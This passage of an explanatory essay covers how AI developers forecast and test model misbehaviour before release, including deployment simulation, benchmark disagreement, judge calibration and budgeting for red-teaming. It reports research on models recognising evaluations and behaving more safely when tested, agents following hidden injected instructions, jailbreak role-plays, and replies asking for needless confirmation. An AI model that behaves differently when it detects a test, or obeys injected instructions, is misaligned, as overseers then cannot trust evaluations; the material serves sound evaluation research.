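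These results are compatible with a correlation of 0.91 because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to about 320 per 100,000 replies, so any method that correctly treats fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will produce a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

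A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another needs to know what will change. In the same data, the correlation between forecast and actual changes, again on a logarithmic scale, is only about 0.39. Excluding calculator hacking raises it to 0.73, so one bad forecast greatly lowers the correlation. Both figures may be too high, because an error in the GPT-5.2 rate would shift both changes in the same direction. Clinical researchers separate patient-level from trial-level association for a similar reason.

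The comparison with the no-change assumption is fragile. The score depends mostly on the common kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulation did very well on lying about tools but very badly on fabricated facts, so the two results nearly cancel out. An earlier analysis of the same forecasts favoured the simulation, though not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then found that they had entered the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was.

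The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, but could treat a large forecast change as a warning. However, OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell a real increase from a fault in the simulation.

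How much these errors matter depends on the decision rule. Suppose a developer should hold back any model that exceeds a certain limit per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Limit | Decision if it assumes no change | Decision based on simulation | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 100 | Release | Hold | Hold |
| Fabricated facts | 200 | Hold | Release | Hold |
| Calculator hacking | 20 | Release | Release | Hold |
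| Calculator hacking | 50 | Release | Release | Release |

With a limit of 50, the 21-fold error does not cause a wrong release decision. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it leads to a false release. The developer could not tell from the correlation or the average error which forecasts could cause a wrong decision.

### Can the simulation improve?

Williams and colleagues traced the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. Because the conversations came from the same model, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. They concluded that with a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the simulation was off because of a difference in the software used to generate replies, which they have since corrected. That is encouraging,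 but the corrected method still needs a test on a new release.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. When a third model compared real and simulated runs, it initially picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model access to the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

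OpenAI has since used the method on a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this result with the release, before it could be compared with the model's behaviour in wider use.

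Even a perfect simulation would have trouble with rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect the current version of its simulation to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It recommends red teaming for rarer failures, but a limited number of tests can't rule those out either, even if every test finds nothing. People may also use a new model in ways that don't appear in old conversations.

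### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 categories.

The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with actual rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For the three models that Williams and colleagues also tested, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, and forecasts from recent private conversations by a factor of 1.75. WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator using them to choose between two similar models would still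 often be wrong.

The public conversations also contain little work by agents. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably explain much of this gap, because the average error over all misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. Still, WildChat seems least useful for predicting how models behave as agents, a use that is growing.

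Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies, and compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models with both scores, the two methods gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs. Everyday behaviour may predict behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about serious ones. They leave open which explanation is right.

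### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

Most developers and evaluators have no recorded forecasts to compare with how models behave after release, so they rely on benchmarks. If two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models differently, at least one of them must measure it poorly.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested five benchmarks on 13 open models. All five take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with instructions for what counts as unsafe. They scored the replies to each set of prompts with all five scorers, which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer.

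Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the prompts, though the researchers treat this as suggestive because they tested only 13 models. The most extreme case was the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, whose own scorer marked 97% of replies to its prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between 12% and 45% of the same replies. A developer that released any model with an unsafe rate below 30% could therefore release the model or hold it back, depending on which scorer it chose.

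A scorer that is always stricter doesn't necessarily change which model looks safest, so the researchers also compared rankings. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their positions, but those in the middle moved a lot. One model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Choosing the wrong model from the middle causes little regret if those models are about equally safe, but the regret could be large if they differ in ways that only some benchmarks detect. The rankings alone can't show which is the case.

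Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks' rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A benchmark's privacy ranking correlated much more strongly with its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than with other benchmarks' privacy rankings. It may be easier to agree on whether a reply helps with fraud than on whether explaining how data breaches work violates anyone's privacy.

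Benchmarks for agents agree even less, partly because they measure different things. In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues examined four of them in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded series of actions was safe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

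Eighteen models completed every benchmark except AgentDojo, and their rankings on the other three differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless actions on R-Judge and the second worst at resisting hidden instructions on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well through incompetence. A developer that took such a score as evidence that the model refuses harmful tasks might find that a more capable model with the same training completes them.

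R-Judge has a different problem. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe cases that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the cases is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A model that labels every case in R-Judge unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690, because 52.7% of the cases are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe cases to some extent. A company that chose a monitoring model by F1 score could therefore pick one that flags everything.

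Wang and colleagues also found that comparing only a few models can mislead. The correlation between one R-Judge measure and AgentHarm was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but it was +0.02 across 18 models.

AgentHarm scores did correlate strongly with safety on a separate test of disguised harmful requests. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so the result supports using either for that purpose. But none of the tests in the study estimates how much harm a model would cause after release.

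### Do benchmark prompts resemble real ones?

Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more similar to one another than to the real queries, with average similarity scores of about 0.18 and less than 0.06, respectively. The results were nearly the same whether the text was represented using word frequencies or a neural network.

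This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do. OpenAI likewise warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average use. The benchmarks may still resemble the requests of people who are trying to cause harm. Kaur could not test this because there is apparently no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

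Weighting benchmark results by how often people make each kind of request removes part of the mismatch. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks published in January 2026, propose the formula

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, using WildChat for the shares of real requests. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rates differed about sevenfold. But requests for sexual content were also more than 100 times as common. By the formula, the model would comply with about one self-harm request per 100,000 queries and about 900 requests for sexual content. (The review's own table gives about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula.)

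The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests in the same category. Deployment simulation doesn't need this assumption because it uses real conversations. The calculation also leaves out harms that the benchmark doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known types of risk, usually with fixed prompts.

### When a model recognises the test

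A test result can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so replaying real conversations seems to remove most of the clues.

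Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined this with harmful requests wrapped in a role-play meant to get past the models' safety training. DeepSeek-V3 answered safely 55% of the time with no hint that this was a test, and every time when its instructions described the evaluation in detail. The rate for a large Mistral model rose from 3% to 78%, but the rate for a small Qwen model stayed at 5%. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the test in 92% of its answers when it could see records of earlier tests, yet only 7% of those answers were safe.

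The detailed description may have encouraged caution by itself, since it included what the evaluation was about and its possible consequences. Without any hints, the models seldom mentioned being tested. The experiment therefore shows that some models behave better when they know they are being tested, but not how much this distorted ordinary tests at the time.

Such a distortion could lead a developer to choose the less safe of two models. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves when it does. Its measured rate is 0.1%. Model B misbehaves in 0.5% of ordinary conversations and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 0.5%. Model A's measured rate is a fifth of model B's, even though it misbehaves twice as often in ordinary conversations.

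If both models recognised 90% of tests and then behaved perfectly, both rates would be ten times too low but the ranking would be correct. The comparison becomes misleading when one model recognises tests more often than the other, and newer models may well be better at it. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, larger models and those that reason before answering recognised tests more often. In September 2026 the AI news site Transformer reported that mentions of being evaluated were much more common in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests less useful. An improvement in test scores from one model to the next could therefore come partly from better recognition of tests.

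### What a misbehaviour rate leaves out

OpenAI's forecasts predict how often a grader will flag the new model's replies, and this rate is itself a proxy for harm. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the actual rates, so if they consistently missed a kind of harm, both would omit it and the two would still agree.

The rates also count every flagged reply in a category equally, and don't measure what happened to the user. About 5 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and about 18 in 100,000 asked for needless confirmation instead of completing the task. If an update doubled the first rate and halved the second, the total would fall from about 23 to 19, but the update would almost certainly be worse for users. Weighting replies by severity requires judging how much worse one kind is than another. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the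 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

Even a severity-weighted rate would not measure consequences, because the same flattering reply, like those from the GPT-4o update, might amuse one user and persuade another to stop taking medication. It would also leave out the benefits of a release, which affect regret as much as the harms do.

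None of these studies reports the regret of an actual release decision. Sheahan and Carroll use the word "regret", but for a score of how well forecasts fit the observed counts. OpenAI says that deployment simulation has informed its release decisions, but it does not describe a decision that the simulation changed or estimate the value of any such change.

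## How should a budget be divided between cheap and expensive tests?

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change what the developer does. The test's value of information is the expected loss under the best action without the test, minus the expected loss under the best rule that uses the test. This value is in the same units as the loss, so a developer can compare it with the price of the test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same definition to the advice an AI system gives a person.

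The value of information can't be negative if the developer uses the best decision rule, because that rule can ignore the test result. In an earlier example, unlimited testing more than doubled the developer's loss only because the developer followed a fixed rule of releasing whatever passed.

### When the same test is worth nothing

In the one-in-ten example, the cheap tests flag 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The table shows the value of these tests at different loss ratios, with the loss from a false hold set at 1.

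| L | Best action without tests | Loss without tests | Loss if the developer releases what passes | Value of the tests, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release everything | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 5 | Release everything | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 9 | Either | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 20 | Hold everything | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 100 | Hold everything | 0.90 | 2.09 | 0 |

The tests are worth most when L is 9. Releasing everything and holding everything are then equally good, so even modest evidence is enough to decide between them. When L is 100, a pass is not strong enough evidence to justify a release, so the tests are worth nothing.

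Tests are hard to grade in general because their value depends so much on L. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluation necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome, but concludes that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is. The value of information is a single number, but it applies only to one decision and one loss ratio, so two people who disagree about L may reasonably disagree about whether to run a test.

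When the losses are commercial, the calculation can be done in dollars. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) estimates that better information about model quality would have been worth roughly $35,000 in one decision about assigning models to paid software tasks.

Test results are also useless if nobody has time to act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluators reported findings every two weeks, while its engineers changed the deployed system only three times. The engineers may have lacked time to fix the problems, although the records would look the same if the company had chosen to bundle many changes into a few releases. If the engineers were short of time, another engineer would have helped the company more than another test.

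### Two tests that are worth more together

Suppose the developer can also pay experts to red-team a model, and that this catches 90% of unsafe models and never flags a safe one. With L = 100, the results for 1,000 candidates are as follows.

| Rule | False releases | False holds | Loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 0 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Release what passes the cheap tests | 20 | 90 | 2.09 |
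| Release what the red team clears | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Release what passes both | 2 | 90 | 0.29 |

Red teaming alone doesn't justify releasing any candidate, even though it looks like an excellent test, because holding every candidate gives a slightly smaller loss. Neither test therefore reduces the loss on its own, but using both reduces it by 0.61 per candidate.

Kaur's rule justifies a release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Passing the cheap tests alone lowers the odds to about 1 to 40, and a clean red-teaming exercise alone lowers them to 1 to 90. Only a model that passes both meets the threshold, with odds of 1 to 405. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly argues that advice should be judged by its value when combined with what the person already knows.

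The developer needs to red-team only the 830 models that pass the cheap tests. This reduces the total loss from 900 to 290, so each exercise is worth up to about 0.73 times the loss from holding back a safe model. If that loss is $10 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $7.3 million per exercise. Red-teaming the 170 flagged models would be a waste, because even after a clean exercise the odds that such a model is unsafe are about 1 to 11, which is high enough that the developer would still hold it.

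With L = 5, the experts should start with the flagged models instead. The developer would otherwise hold all 170, including 90 safe ones. Releasing those that the red team clears reduces the loss on this group from 90 to 40, or by 0.29 per exercise. Red-teaming the models that passed reduces the loss on that group from 100 to 10, but only by 0.11 per exercise because the group is so large.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two tiers of tests, automated evaluations and expert "deep dives". By this calculation, a developer with two such tiers that greatly fears a false release should send the experts to the models that look safe in the automated results, though it might seem more natural to send them where those results look worst.

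### When both tests miss the same models

These figures assume that the red team catches 90% of the unsafe models that passed the cheap tests, the same rate as for unsafe models in general, but the rate might differ. Out of 1,000 candidates, the red team misses 10 unsafe models and the cheap tests miss 20. The value of combining them depends on how many unsafe models both miss.

| Unsafe models that both tests miss | Loss per model if the developer releases what passes both | Value of each red-teaming exercise |
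|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0 |

In the last row, the red team still catches 90% of all unsafe models but only half of those that passed the cheap tests, so the developer is better off holding every model. To be useful, the red team has to catch about 60% of the unsafe models that the cheap tests miss.

Some overlap is likely in practice. A model that recognises tests may behave well in both the automated tests and the red-teaming, and both may depend on the same judge model to recognise harm. Experts may also begin with the kinds of attack that the automated tests already cover. A developer could measure the overlap by training some models to be unsafe, keeping those that pass the cheap tests, and giving them to the red team. A developer that hasn't done this has a good reason to choose a red team that works differently from its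 automated tests, even one with a lower overall catch rate.

### Which replies should an expert read?

A developer faces the same choice within a single test. A judge model can grade every reply for almost nothing, but its mistakes bias the measured failure rate. An expert makes fewer mistakes but costs far more. The developer can use both by having the judge grade every reply and the expert grade a random sample, then using the expert's grades to correct the judge's average.

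Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how large that sample should be. If the developer picks replies for the expert at random, the best share is

p = √[(c_judge / c_expert) × e / (v − e)]

where c_judge and c_expert are the prices of one grade, e is the average squared difference between the two grades, and v is the variance of the expert's grades. For yes-or-no grades, e is simply the share of replies on which they disagree.

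Suppose 20% of replies are harmful, the judge disagrees with the expert on 2%, and the expert costs 100 times as much as the judge. Then v is 0.16, and the expert should read about 4% of replies. This split gives the same precision as using the expert alone, at a fifth of the cost.

Now suppose only 1% of replies are harmful. A judge that is right 98% of the time then makes twice as many mistakes as there are harmful replies. The variance v falls to 0.0099, which is less than e. By the same analysis, the judge's grades are useless as they stand, and the developer should have the expert read everything.

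The developer can do better by giving the judge's grades less weight, but the gain is limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study the best possible correction of this kind in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge can grade an unlimited number of replies and its grades have correlation ρ with the true ones, the developer needs 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as it would without the judge. They prove that 1 − ρ² can't fall below a half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In the example with 1% harmful replies, the judge saves at most about a third of the expert's work, and it saves that much only if it never misses a harmful reply.

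Choosing which replies to send to the expert can also help. The best policy sends more of the replies that the judge is likely to get wrong. When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, this policy needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader alone would have needed for the same precision. But their expensive grader was also a language model, and they used data from other pairs of models to set up the policy. On a question-answering task with human grades, choosing the replies was little better than random sampling, because the judge's uncertainty varied little between answers.

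### Calibrate, audit, refuse

The correction above needs expert labels for every model the developer tests. It would be cheaper to learn the judge's errors on one model and apply the same correction to the next, but the next model may write in a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a method that reuses the correction and pays for a small check each time:

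1. Run all the systems on the same prompts and have a cheap judge score every reply.
2. Buy expensive labels for a small random share of one system's replies.
3. Use these labels to fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected expensive score. The recommended version also uses the length of the reply, because judges tend to favour long answers.
4. Convert the scores of all the other systems with the same curve, and average them.
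5. For each new system, buy about 50 to 200 more expensive labels and check whether the converted scores are right on average.
6. If they are not, refit the curve with labels from that system or refuse to state its score.

This is a version of the surrogate index. Economists usually have to assume that the index still works in a new experiment, but here the developer checks this by measuring a few outcomes. The requirement is also weaker than Prentice's central condition, because errors on individual replies don't matter if they cancel out in the average.

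Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The systems were a Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with altered instructions, a larger Llama model, and a version told to confuse and mislead its users. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 provided the expensive labels, which cost about 16 times as much.

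With expensive labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of system pairs correctly and cost $4.05, instead of the $55 needed to label everything. That 14-fold saving excludes the cost of audits. At the same price per label, auditing the other four systems with 200 labels each would add about $1.76 and reduce the saving to about ninefold.

The 99% is also a best case; the average across all the sample sizes and label shares tested was 94%, compared with 91% for the judge's raw scores. Calibration made much more difference to the scores themselves than to the ranking. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw scores never contained the true average, while those from the full method did so about 95% of the time. A developer whose rule is "release if the failure rate is below 1%" needs an accurate estimate of that rate, not just a correct ranking.

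The audit passed three of the four new systems and rejected the misleading one, which the judge had overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This system was bad enough to rank last anyway, but its converted score would have been very inaccurate.

The main limitation of this experiment is that GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels, so the 99% measures agreement with GPT-5. People might have ranked the systems differently. The judge and GPT-5 come from the same company and used the same grading instructions, so they may well make some of the same mistakes, which the audit could not detect.

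A smaller experiment on programming problems avoided this limit because unit tests showed whether each program worked. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The audit rejected a system told to write faulty code. It also rejected GPT-4o mini itself, whose pass rate the judge had overestimated by 6.5 percentage points. For the two systems that passed, labels for 5% of the programs reduced the error by 18%, and labels for 25% reduced it by 60%. These gains are smaller than those in the larger experiment.

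The audit checks averages, so it can easily miss rare harms. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, an audit of 200 replies has an 82% chance of containing none. The estimate can also be biased when the calibration set has a different mix of examples from the set being evaluated. In a test on pairs of answers, one system won about half the time. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on a set where it won only 30% of the time, their estimate was 14 points too low. An older correction based on the judge's error rates had almost no bias in this test, though it was less precise when the mixes matched. A developer that calibrates a judge on red-teaming prompts, where harmful replies are common, could therefore get a biased estimate for ordinary use.

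### How many expensive labels to buy

Landesberg and Narayan also give a rule for dividing the budget. Let n be the number of cheap scores and m the number of expensive labels. Some of the uncertainty in the final estimate comes from having a limited number of prompts, and shrinks as σ²_eval/n. The rest comes from fitting the curve on few labels, and shrinks as σ²_cal/m. The best division for a fixed budget is

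m / n = √(c_cheap / c_expensive) × √(σ²_cal / σ²_eval)

Because of the square root, labels that cost 100 times as much should be only ten times as rare, so the developer spends more on them in total.

In their own experiment, about 90% of the uncertainty in a run with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels came from the curve. The rule gives a best label share of 17%, while this run used 5%. For the same money, about 490 prompts and 83 labels would have reduced the variance by a quarter.

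At the best division, the share of the uncertainty that comes from the curve equals the share of the money spent on expensive labels, which gives a simple way to check a budget without the formula. In this run the shares were 90% and 44%, so there were clearly too few labels. If one curve serves several systems, the best share of labels is higher still, about 38% for five systems, because each label then improves five estimates.

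This rule minimises the error of an estimate, which is not quite the same as minimising regret. A developer whose estimate is far from its release threshold gains nothing from more precision.

### When evidence settles the action

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, start from the action instead of the estimate. They call a benchmark complete for a decision if all candidates with the same benchmark results require the same action. If two candidates have identical results but one should be released and the other held, the developer can't tell from the results which one to release.

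The cheap tests in the one-in-ten example are incomplete in this sense, because the 830 models that pass include 20 that the developer should hold. Mansouri and Arai prove that no further analysis of the same results can fix this. A confidence interval or a recalibrated score is calculated from those results, so it is the same for both candidates. The developer has to measure something else or add an assumption it has good reason to trust.

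A release decision usually doesn't need complete evidence. Of the 812 models that pass both the cheap tests and the red team, two are unsafe, but releasing all 812 is still the right decision at L = 100. Mansouri and Arai also give a version that accounts for losses, in which the value of a new measurement is the expected loss of the best rule without it minus the expected loss of the best rule with it. This is again the value of information.

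Researchers tested a simple policy on public data from toxicology and materials science. The policy decides a case immediately if all similar past cases had the same answer, and otherwise obtains the missing measurement. They compared it with a policy of following the majority of similar past cases.

| | Toxicology (Tox21) | Materials (JARVIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence already available | Results of seven other laboratory tests | Predicted formation energy |
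| Question to decide | Does the compound trigger a particular stress response? | Is the band gap, an electrical property, above a threshold? |
| Wrong decisions by majority | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Cases the policy decides at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Wrong decisions under the policy | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Break-even price of a measurement | 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision | 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision |

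The break-even price of a measurement is the cost of a wrong decision multiplied by the number of wrong decisions avoided per measurement. If a wrong decision about a material costs $1,000, the policy saves money as long as a measurement costs less than $207. For the compounds, the limit is about $12, because the majority rule was already seldom wrong. These limits assume that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If every mistake avoided were a missed toxic compound, and each cost 100 times as much, the limit for the compounds would be 100 times as high.

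The policy measured the true answer in more than 97% of cases, so its low error rates are less impressive than they look. The results mainly show that the existing evidence could replace very few measurements.

Mansouri and Arai also compared ways to choose the next measurement. In a second test on materials, adding the measurement that best resolved the decision settled 72.0% of cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54%. Policies that added the most uncertain measurement, or the one most like the existing benchmark, settled 15.1%, with 3.69% wrong. The comparison was rather one-sided, because the better measurement was a second calculation of the band gap and had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer, while the alternative was formation energy with added noise. But a developer could easily make the same mistake as the weaker policies by buying a larger version of a benchmark it already runs.

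None of these data concern AI safety. The policy also depends on having an expensive test that gives the true answer, such as a chemist's laboratory test. No test available before release reveals how much harm and benefit a model will cause, so an AI developer can only pay for a better proxy.

### Sending tests where failures cost most

A developer can also decide how to spend its budget as results come in. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* on an airline customer service agent, using 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score from 1 (the agent only had to look something up) to 5 (it had to do something irreversible).

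The method is a form of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, the evaluator keeps a range of plausible failure rates, which is wide at first and narrows with each trial. Before each trial, it draws a rate at random from every scenario's range, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios that might fail badly therefore get more trials early on, and those that keep succeeding gradually get fewer. The full version also uses features of a scenario, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict failures before the first trial.

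With 50 trials, the adaptive method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that an evaluator with perfect foresight could have found, while dividing the trials evenly across scenarios found 25%. The even split used about a third of its trials on scenarios in which the agent never failed, compared with 2.8% for the adaptive method. A simple rule that usually picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate found 82%, so most of the gain doesn't require a sophisticated method. The advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. With 700 trials, the adaptive method found nearly all of the failures and the even split found 81%.

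These results may not carry over to rare harms. The agent failed often, in about 22 of 50 trials when they were divided evenly, so there were soon failures for the method to use. A red team that sees one success in 1,000 attempts would have little to guide it beyond the impact scores. The measure also counts repeated failures in the same scenario. With 50 trials, the method found about 44 failures on average, many of them probably repeats. A developer that wants to find as many different faults as possible would need another measure.

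Adaptive testing also makes the results harder to use in a release decision. The trials are not a random sample of scenarios, so the share that fail greatly overstates the overall failure rate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario as safe when it has had few trials, because it remains unexamined. A developer could keep part of the budget for randomly chosen tests to estimate the failure rate, and use the rest to look for faults to fix.

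Successive halving is a simpler adaptive method for choosing among several systems. The evaluator tests all the candidates briefly, drops the weaker half, and repeats with more tests for the rest. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that this method met its target for choosing a good agent at 6.6% of the cost of running every test on every agent. Its advantage for safety is that the surviving model has had the most testing. But the early rounds are too short to reveal rare failures, so the evaluator may drop a model with many minor faults and keep one with a single serious fault.

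Early results can also be useless for deciding how to divide the remaining budget. *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (2026) examines automated searches for flaws in programs that run on blockchains. After 100 runs of each search, none of five signals predicted better than chance which searches would find a flaw in the next 50 runs. Even dividing the runs according to a perfect ranking of how easily each search would find a flaw achieved only about 29% of the possible improvement over an equal division, because a ranking doesn't show how many more runs each search needs.

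Designing tests around the decision can also require a large budget. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares two test designs. One is meant to settle whether a team of people and AI agents beats either working alone, and the other is meant to measure performance precisely. In simulations, the decision-focused design had only caught up with the other at 8,000 measurements, but it was well ahead at 20,000. With a small budget, neither design could reliably detect the differences that the decision depended on.

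## What stands in the way of measuring regret for real releases?

To calculate the regret of a release rule, a developer needs to know how each model turned out in use, or would have turned out if released. It has partial information about the models it released and almost none about those it held back.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem: a decision-maker learns the outcome only for the cases it accepts. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a bank, which learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer, which learns how well a candidate works only by hiring them. Likewise, nobody will learn how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in use, because OpenAI cancelled it. Since only false releases can come to light, a developer that learns only from visible mistakes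 will tend to make its rule more cautious.

Researchers can still calculate a range for regret when some outcomes are missing. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes partial identification, in which researchers report every answer that fits the data instead of filling the gaps with assumptions. Suppose a company has considered 100 models, released 80 and held 20, and has found that four of the 80 did more harm than good. Between 4% and 24% of the 100 models were then unsafe, depending on how many of the held models were. If a false hold counts as a loss of 1 and a false release as a loss of L = 5, the regret of the company's rule is between 0.20 and 0.40 per model. If L is 100, it is between 4.00 and 4.20, so the unknown number of false holds makes little difference.

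The same record is much better for judging a stricter rule than a more lenient one. If a stricter rule would have held ten of the 80 released models, the company knows how all ten turned out and can calculate the change in loss exactly. If a more lenient rule would have released five of the 20 held models, the company knows only that, with L = 100, the change in loss would have been between a decrease of 5 and an increase of 500.

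Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show how to make such ranges as narrow as the data allow. They use "regret" for the difference in performance between a proposed rule and the existing one, which is often the more practical comparison. Their main insight is that cases rejected by both rules cancel out of this difference. With L = 5, the existing rule above loses between 20 and 40 in total, and the lenient rule between 20 and 60. Both rules hold the same 15 models and lose the same amount on them, so the change in loss depends only on the other five models and must be between −5 and +25. Subtracting one total range from the other would give a wider range, from −20 to +40.

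An exact answer requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes two, which resemble the conditions on Xu and colleagues' estimator. Release must be as good as random among models with the same recorded characteristics, and every kind of model must have some chance of release. Neither assumption is plausible here, because a developer may hold back a model over something testers noticed that isn't recorded in any score, and a rule such as "never release above a 1% failure rate" gives some models no chance of release.

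Differences between decision-makers can also narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the most lenient and the most stringent decision-makers determine its limits. This works well in a court where judges receive similar cases, because lenient judges release defendants whom strict ones would detain. AI developers don't receive similar cases, since each builds its own models. Still, when one company releases a model that a rival would have held back, the outcome is some evidence about what the rival's caution achieves.

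### Too few releases

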